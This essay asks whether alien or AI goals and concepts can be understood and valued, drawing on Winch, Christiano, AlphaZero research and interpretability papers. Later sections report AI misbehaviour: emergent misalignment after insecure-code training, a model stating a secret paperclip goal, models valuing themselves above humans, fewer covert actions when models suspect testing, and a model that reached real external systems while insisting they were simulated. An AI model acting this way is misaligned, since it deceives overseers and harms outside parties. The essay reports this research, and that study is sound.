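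Winch also thought that we can see the point of a people's rules only by relating them to ways of making sense of human life. A rite performed over the crops, for example, may help people live with the knowledge that crops can fail whatever they do. He believed that certain notions, namely birth, death and sexual relations, limit what any human life can be like. Every society has to deal with these, so a stranger trying to understand a society's rules can start with them.

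The visitors could learn exactly what the composition means to the composers and still think it wrong to let children go hungry for it. They don't have to accept that outsiders have no right to criticise a practice that makes sense only within a way of life. A later article that shares Winch's title, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, discusses a similar claim about religion, that it has its own standards of reason and is therefore safe from outside criticism. Some people suspect that believers use this claim to avoid awkward questions, and according to the article, Wittgenstein probably wouldn't have accepted it.

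*Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) instead criticizes philosophers for failing to notice that people in such societies can be secular. The visitors could make a similar mistake by assuming that every composer is devoted to the composition, when some may find it boring. A bored composer might even be the best one to ask about it, because she would know what the others see in it but wouldn't take that for granted.

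The Azande became a very popular example. Sharrock's *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* mentions a "heartfelt protest" from a colleague who was tired of hearing about them. They are a useful example partly because Evans-Pritchard learned their way of life. While living among them, he consulted the oracle to make everyday decisions, and he reported that this was as satisfactory a way of running his home as any other he knew.

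Anthropologists have learned to live in many societies very different from their own, so a person can come to see the point of customs that baffled him at first. But Evans-Pritchard had much in common with his Azande hosts. Like them, he had been a child, could fall ill and knew that he would die, and he could easily imagine being afraid of a neighbour. They asked the oracle questions that he might have wanted to ask too. His success is therefore weak evidence that a human could do the same among aliens.

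Suppose the composers reproduce by budding, each new composer starts with all its parent's memories, and they die only in accidents. They would have no sexual relations and no childhood, and death would mean something different to them. The visitors could still memorise every rule the composers follow, but Winch's starting points would help them much less to see why anybody cared about the rules. The visitors might do better with friendship, which the female bird in the parable about nests thought more likely than humour to arise in other species. They might understand why a composer had written a section for a dead friend long before they understood the jokes in it.

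### Two hasty verdicts

The composition may have a point even if the visitors can't see it, just as mathematics has a point that a Neanderthal might not have seen.

Failing to see a point in something is stronger evidence that it has none if the observer would probably have seen one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives a 50 per cent probability to a stranger's hobby having a point, and that she never sees a point where there is none. If the stranger is human, the observer would notice a real point four times out of five, so seeing none lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. If the stranger is an alien and she would notice a real point only one time in twenty, seeing none lowers it only to about 49 per cent. The visitors' failure to see the point of the composition therefore mainly reflects their own limits and is weak evidence that it has none.

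If a composer asked one of the visitors why she wanted her children to be happy, she could mention a few benefits of happiness, but she would probably soon say, "Because they're my children." A composer who had never had children might find this no more helpful than "It is the work." Lenman observes that we tend to ask for an explanation when somebody lacks a usual desire, as when a man of 25 has no interest in sex. Among the composers, the visitors would be the ones who lacked a usual desire, so they would have to explain themselves.

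The intelligence of such creatures doesn't show that they have a worthwhile goal that humans are too limited to appreciate. Bostrom's sand-counting machine could be far more intelligent than any human, and its goal would still be nothing more than counting grains of sand. Unless intelligence leads minds to discover what is worth doing and to want it, which remains disputed, a mind can be brilliant at pursuing something worthless. Inferring a worthwhile goal from intelligence would also give the benefit of the doubt to a clever species that bred animals in order to torment them.

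The composers' intelligence gives the visitors some reason to trust their judgment about how to achieve a goal. If the composers worked on the composition only because they thought it brought rain, they would probably have noticed by now that it doesn't. But their intelligence cannot show that the composition is worth wanting for its own sake.

### The value of strange successors

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have argued about whether alien goals could have value, because a machine might end up pursuing goals its makers never intended. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses a 2018 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when people should be happy to be succeeded by an "unaligned" AI, one that isn't trying to do what they want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a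 10 per cent chance of human extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

If we built an unaligned AI, its own flourishing might be worth something, which would make up for part of the value we lost. Christiano guessed that it would make up for about a quarter, but he was very uncertain and said that more thought might reduce this to nothing or raise it above 90 per cent.

Christiano warns that we may owe an AI kindness without having any reason to be glad about what it does. Likewise, it would be wrong to hurt the composers even if their composition were worthless. People who think of AI as humanity's children tend to imagine it spreading through the universe and making its own strange kind of art. Christiano replies that we could just as well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own strange kind of profit. He doesn't think either comparison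 is accurate.

He does think that some unaligned successors would be good, and his main example is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation, much as ours evolved on Earth. He finds the golden rule compelling and would extend it to aliens, so he would be reluctant to treat such a civilisation in a way he would not want it to treat us. He also doubts that a civilisation's value depends on small details, such as whether its planets are 10 per cent smaller than ours.

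One reader objected that if we approve of this civilisation because its values are somewhat like ours, it is aligned with us after all. Another distinguished between pursuing a human value in a way we don't yet understand and pursuing no human value at all. As an example of the first, a caveman might pity us for having no cave or campfire, but he would feel better once somebody explained houses to him.

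The distinction is sensible, but the visitors would have difficulty applying it. The composers may be pursuing beauty in a way that humans can't follow, or something that has nothing to do with beauty. In either case, the visitors can confirm only that each section has a prime number of parts.

Nate Soares, who wrote the parable of the birds with Yudkowsky, is much more worried than Christiano about what an AI would do with the universe. But he would still consider it a good outcome if strange minds filled the future with kinds of fun that he struggled to understand. He fears a future with no fun at all, like an art gallery with nobody there to enjoy it. He also argues that wishing strange creatures well is a human value, which other minds need not share. For example, an ant queen has no reason to be fond of us just because we are fond of her and hope she gets what she wants.

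Christiano and Soares agree that a goal can be valuable even if humans find it hard to understand. They disagree about how likely other minds are to care about anyone else. Christiano points out that humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks an AI might too. Soares tried to restate this argument with numbers. The only kind of advanced mind we have seen has some of this kindness, so we might start with a probability of about 50 per cent that another kind would have it. The peculiarities of human history might lower this to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent. It's hard to defend any of these figures with only one example.

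Soares and Christiano also disagree about what it means to be kind to an alien. Soares says he might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but would rather spend it helping them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. Christiano replies that if creatures disliked the help they were getting, most people would notice and try something else. Soares doubts that humans could give very alien minds power and wisdom without making things worse for them. One reader asked why we couldn't just leave the aliens alone. That would be good advice to the visitors as long as the composers didn't need the visitors' planet.

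Another reader said he would spend a large part of his resources to end factory farming, yet would not mind a future without chickens. Someone could feel the same way about the composers, hoping they never suffer but not caring whether anyone carries on their work.

People's answers may also depend on which strange goal they imagine. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people see little value in the goals of unaligned AIs because they picture a machine that makes paperclips. The evidence is weak, since it is partly an informal Twitter poll, but the suggestion is plausible. The composers probably benefit from the opposite effect, because their work resembles music, which most humans already like. If the visitors had found them sorting gravel into heaps that each held a prime number of stones, many people would be less inclined to see value in it.

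## What AI systems show about unfamiliar concepts and goals

The visitors know that the composers call some sections "velt", but they can't look inside the composers' heads to see what makes them use the word. Researchers can do something close to this with an AI system, because they can read every number in it while it works, change some of the numbers, and run it again from the same starting point. Nobody can do that with a whale or a person, so AI systems are the only non-human reasoners we can examine in such detail. But the numbers are unlabeled, like the parts of a brain.

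An AI system may use an unfamiliar method, with steps that nobody expected but that people can follow afterwards. It may use an unfamiliar concept, grouping things in a way that matches no human concept. Or it may have an unfamiliar goal. Any of these can occur without the others. Bostrom's hypothetical sand-counting machine has a very odd goal, but it could pursue that goal with familiar tools and ordinary arithmetic.

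### Chess concepts from a machine

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its goal is to win, or to draw if it can't win, so anything strange about its play must come from its methods or its concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many of the concepts in the program's neural network were ones human players use, although it had never seen a human game. This fits Minsky's expectation that minds with the same problems will find similar ideas, but the problem in this case was a game that humans had invented.

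Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that were not ours. AlphaZero combines a network that judges positions with a search that looks several moves ahead. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. Each position along a line produces a long list of numbers, z, inside the network. They looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied this condition at every step:

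v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The weighted total is therefore at least as high when AlphaZero follows its plan. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues favoured weights that were mostly zero and treated each v as a candidate concept, without needing a name for it or any idea in advance of what it might be.

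Schut and colleagues then tested whether each candidate concept could help a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than one in five of the relevant positions. The weaker player trained on some positions that exemplified the concept and then faced new ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To find out whether the rest were new to humans, the researchers checked whether they could reconstruct each one more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. They dropped the 27.1 per cent of remaining candidates that failed this test.

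Finally, the researchers taught 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

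| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying | Puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Between them they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, which seems right for an experiment with four people and about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only that AlphaZero often plays odd-looking moves, and searched harder for those. Schut and colleagues think players this experienced are less likely to be influenced this way. They checked for a similar effect in the AI students by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's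 games, and those students improved much less. But all four grandmasters studied the chosen positions, so we can't make the same comparison for them.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The only difference is that the pawn now stands on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

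Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. AlphaZero may therefore have had an unfamiliar method here rather than an unfamiliar concept. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position in the long run, but warn that this may not capture it. The grandmaster who studied it still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

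### Grandmasters and the Neanderthal

The experiment is somewhat encouraging for anyone in the Neanderthal's position. People learned something from a non-human reasoner by studying worked examples that a research team had carefully selected. They shared no language with it and probably couldn't have said exactly what they had learned. The Neanderthal only watched the mathematicians for a month. He might have learned more in an afternoon if they had given him well-chosen problems with solutions.

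But the grandmasters began much closer to AlphaZero than he did to the mathematicians. They already knew the rules and the aim of the game, and had spent most of their lives on it. Schut and colleagues recruited them because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human chess could learn concepts beyond it.

The experiment was also unlikely to find a concept that humans cannot learn. A candidate had to be teachable to a weaker version of AlphaZero before any human saw it, and the method could find only concepts that a simple weighted total can represent. Some of the 97.6 per cent that failed probably represented familiar concepts or applied to a single position, so we can't treat that group as ideas beyond human reach. We also can't conclude much from the five concepts on which nobody improved, because a player's score on each depended on so few puzzles.

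Throughout the experiment, the grandmasters knew that AlphaZero was trying to checkmate its opponent, so they could treat a queen sacrifice as a means to that goal and look for the reason. If they hadn't known the goal of chess, a player who gave up her queen for two lesser pieces might have seemed to dislike queens. The visitors don't know the composers' goals, so they could easily mistake an unfamiliar method for an unfamiliar goal.

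### Representations without a human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider whether a large language model, a program trained to predict text, might rely on distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these distinctions xeno-representations and contrast them with scientific ideas that human researchers would be unlikely to think of but could understand once someone stated them.

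Locating a representation in an AI system is different from interpreting it. Researchers have done both with refusal. They found a pattern in language models' internal numbers that goes with declining a request. When they removed the pattern, the models refused much less, and when they added it, the models refused more. If researchers found another pattern that appeared reliably in certain situations and had a consistent effect on the model's behaviour when altered, but nobody could say what those situations had in common, they would have located the representation without interpreting it. Similarly, a Neanderthal who saw two mathematicians cross out the same line could tell that they shared a standard without understanding what it was.

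Pierucci and colleagues would accept a pattern as a candidate if researchers can find it repeatedly, if changing it affects what the model does, and if attempts to describe its meaning keep failing or disagreeing while the pattern stays stable. Researchers need to test the effect of changing the pattern because, in some experiments, parts of a model varied closely with a feature that people could name but had little influence on the model's calculations.

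### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues use an argument about infinite sets to show that xeno-representations are possible. They consider a model with infinitely many possible internal states, where any way of dividing the states into two groups counts as a possible property. A human description, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols, and we could put all such strings in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every way of dividing an infinite set in two, so some properties have no finite description.

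Real computers have a finite number of states, but they still have far more possible properties than people could describe. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so a system with N states has 2^N possible properties. For example, 30 on-off switches have about a billion possible settings, and therefore about 10^323,000,000 possible properties. With an alphabet of 100 characters, we can write only 10^2,000,000 different texts that are a million characters long, about the length of a long novel. Almost every property of the switches would therefore need a description longer than that.

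The argument would apply equally well to a set of 30 switches, and nobody would conclude that the switches contain alien concepts. Almost all of their properties are arbitrary lists of settings that have nothing in common. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most mathematical properties of a model's states have no significance for the model, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any properties that humans cannot interpret.

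No real model can use properties that have no finite description. A trained model is a finite file, and that file and the program that runs it determine every distinction the model makes. We can therefore describe any of these distinctions, for example as "the states in which this part of the calculation gives a number above 3". This is a poor description because it locates the distinction without explaining what it means. A model could still rely on a distinction whose shortest helpful description is too long or intricate for any human to follow, but the number of properties that have no finite description gives us no reason to think that any model does.

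Pierucci and colleagues also say that researchers who examine language models keep finding familiar concepts because most of them look for familiar concepts. Researchers usually start with something they can name, such as truth or deception, and then search for a matching pattern. This is a good reason not to treat their findings as a complete list of what the model contains. But it isn't evidence that the rest of the model contains anything alien, and the rest may be mostly noise and partial calculations.

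*Xeno-Interpretability* reports no confirmed xeno-representation. Its examples are hypothetical, and some wouldn't be very alien. One, called an "echoid", makes it more likely that words far apart in a text share a letter, which anyone can understand. Another responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a picture in which the main figure turns out to be part of the background. We might say each of these overturns an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

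Such a case would be hard to confirm. Researchers who failed to describe a pattern might just not have thought of the right description yet, so their failure, like the Neanderthal's, would not prove that they could not understand the idea.

### A word for what the machine has found

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever ask what people should do if an AI system uses a concept that humans lack. Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather reports, crime figures and traffic data into a program, which picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The program may have detected an unknown disease, or it may have found a cause that fits none of our categories, in which case we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

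The researchers could invent the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the program's red light flash. They could then report that gloobish cases were rising and perhaps save some lives. But they would understand the word only indirectly, like the Neanderthal who borrows the word "proof" from people who know what it means. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean what the program's signal means. People come to share meanings with one another partly by deferring to experts, but it isn't clear that a person can defer to a machine in the same way, especially if deference involves respecting what the expert knows.

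A more modest approach is to find a similar or partly overlapping human concept. We already do this when we describe a painting in words, which convey only some of what it shows. The researchers might also learn the program's category from examples, as the grandmasters may have done. This should be easier if they know that the program is sorting cases into kinds. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making program that keeps redesigning its conventions until its maps mix distance, time and politics in ways that no human can read. We would not even know which parts of such a map were supposed to stand for things.

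Familiar words may also have unfamiliar meanings. When a program prints "Lucie is high risk", the sentence may not mean what it would if a bank clerk wrote it. If the composers learn English, the visitors should not assume that they use its words with their usual meanings.

Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have alien concepts, but don't claim to have found any. They regard AI systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien", partly because people built them to make distinctions that people care about, such as whether a tumour is malignant.

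### The character and the program behind it

AlphaZero's designers chose its goal. It is less clear what goals a language model has, or whether it has any. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, argues that people can describe an assistant's motives in roughly human terms.

A language model first learns to continue texts. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough human writing, it can simulate many characters. Its developer then trains it further so that it normally plays one of them, a helpful assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story, and it makes sense to ask what the character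 wants even if it makes no sense to ask what the program wants.

The theory explains some otherwise puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who slips security holes into somebody's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so according to Marks and colleagues, the training made the assistant more like a malicious character. Similar training didn't have this effect when the instructions openly asked for insecure code. We would expect this if the theory is right, because a person who writes insecure code on request may only be doing as she was told.

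Researchers have also identified the character in a model's internal patterns. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared these patterns before and after such training. The pattern that most influenced the model's bad behaviour was one they called a "toxic persona". Marks and colleagues add that the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary texts.

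Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its training encouraged it to make paperclips. They think it took this strange goal from human stories about dangerous AI.

A rival view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the program has its own goals and plays the assistant only because doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues do not rule this out, and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their own theory explains. At the other extreme, the program might run the character as an operating system runs software, without having any goals.

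Researchers can't easily choose between these views by observing an assistant's behavior, because an agent only playing a helpful character might behave exactly like a sincere one. Examining the model's internals helps, but Marks and colleagues point out that patterns a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it developed later. If so, researchers will mostly notice the human-like patterns.

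Marks and colleagues also have to explain behaviour that no human would show, such as a model that is good at advanced mathematics but ranks 9.11 above 9.9. They compare this to a novelist who gives a character a false belief because the novelist shares it. This is plausible for arithmetic mistakes, but it could make the theory too easy to defend, because any inhuman behaviour could be explained away as a badly written character. They do say that text would count against the theory if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as passing coded messages.

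Even if there is a hidden agent, its goal could be one we would understand. It might want only more computing power, or to be left alone, and the difficulty would be discovering this. From outside, a hidden goal would look much the same as one we could not understand.

### Measuring what a model prefers

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted preferences to language models' choices. The usual way to do this is to offer a model many pairs of outcomes, record which it chooses, and give each outcome a number so that those with higher numbers win more often. In one common formula, the chance that the model will choose A over B is:

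P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the numbers for the two outcomes, and e is about 2.718. As an invented example, suppose a model chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. Then A's number is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's. A's number is therefore 2 higher than C's, so the formula predicts that the model will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. If it does, the three numbers summarise its choices well, but if it usually chooses C, no set of numbers will fit them well.

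Pierucci and colleagues report that Mazeika's team found substantial coherence in the models' choices. Minai's *Bounded Alignment* (2025) adds that coherent values emerged as the models became larger, and that some of those values were disturbing. In some cases, models valued themselves above humans.

Minai objects that the results depend on how researchers question the model, and that they will probably miss any values they failed to imagine. The visitors had this problem when they left the audience of the dead off their list. The wording of a question and the order of its options can also matter. If a model tended to choose the first option, its preferences would seem to change when the order changed. Researchers can correct for this by asking each question in both orders, but they may not think of every such effect. They are also limited to asking about differences that human language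 can express, and the Neanderthal's ranking test had the same limit.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that the numbers summarise a pattern of choices without identifying what inside the model produces it. Several explanations may fit the pattern, as also happens when an observer infers rewards from behaviour.

More recent work suggests that models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models that reasoned explicitly about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and took more when researchers removed that reasoning. A preference a model expresses in a questionnaire may therefore not guide what it does elsewhere.

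A model's account of its situation can also mislead. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which it had told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake let them reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its working notes that everything was simulated, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. If it had attacked those systems only because it believed they weren't real, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it, but it did not reliably do so. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its notes alone. Pierucci and colleagues rightly do not treat this as evidence of an alien concept, because people also tell themselves convenient stories.

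### Why these are poor samples of alien minds

Language models learn from human writing and are rewarded for giving polite answers, so we should expect them to have human concepts and motives, whatever other minds are like. Similarly, suppose humans raised aliens from birth, gave them only human books to read, and rewarded them for years for polite answers. Finding human-sounding motives in those aliens would tell us little about how their species develops without human influence.

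Models can also move away from human language when their training rewards something else. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which programs that already used human language were trained further on a shared task. The programs could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted from ordinary language. In other experiments, programs invented their own signals and did almost perfectly at their task, although people could make little sense of the signals. So the models' resemblance to us depends partly on what we reward, and a species that had never read a human sentence might lack it entirely. But signals that people find hard to decode may still express simple ideas.

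In other ways, as Bostrom suggested, an AI system may be less like us than an alien would be. Minai observes that we can guess why a bird flies away from us or why a bee stings when we swat at it, because we also avoid danger and defend ourselves. He expects future AI systems with drives of their own to be far harder to understand than any animal, since they need not share our vulnerabilities, family ties or ageing. If he is right, we could learn little about the composers from those machines, because the composers evolved as we did.

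AlphaZero is a better comparison to an alien species in one respect, because it learned without human examples. But humans invented the games it played and chose its goal. A closer comparison would be a system that developed without human text, in an environment humans hadn't designed, and acquired goals that no designer chose. Researchers could guess its goals from its behaviour, as the visitors have to do, and then examine its internals to check how often they were right.
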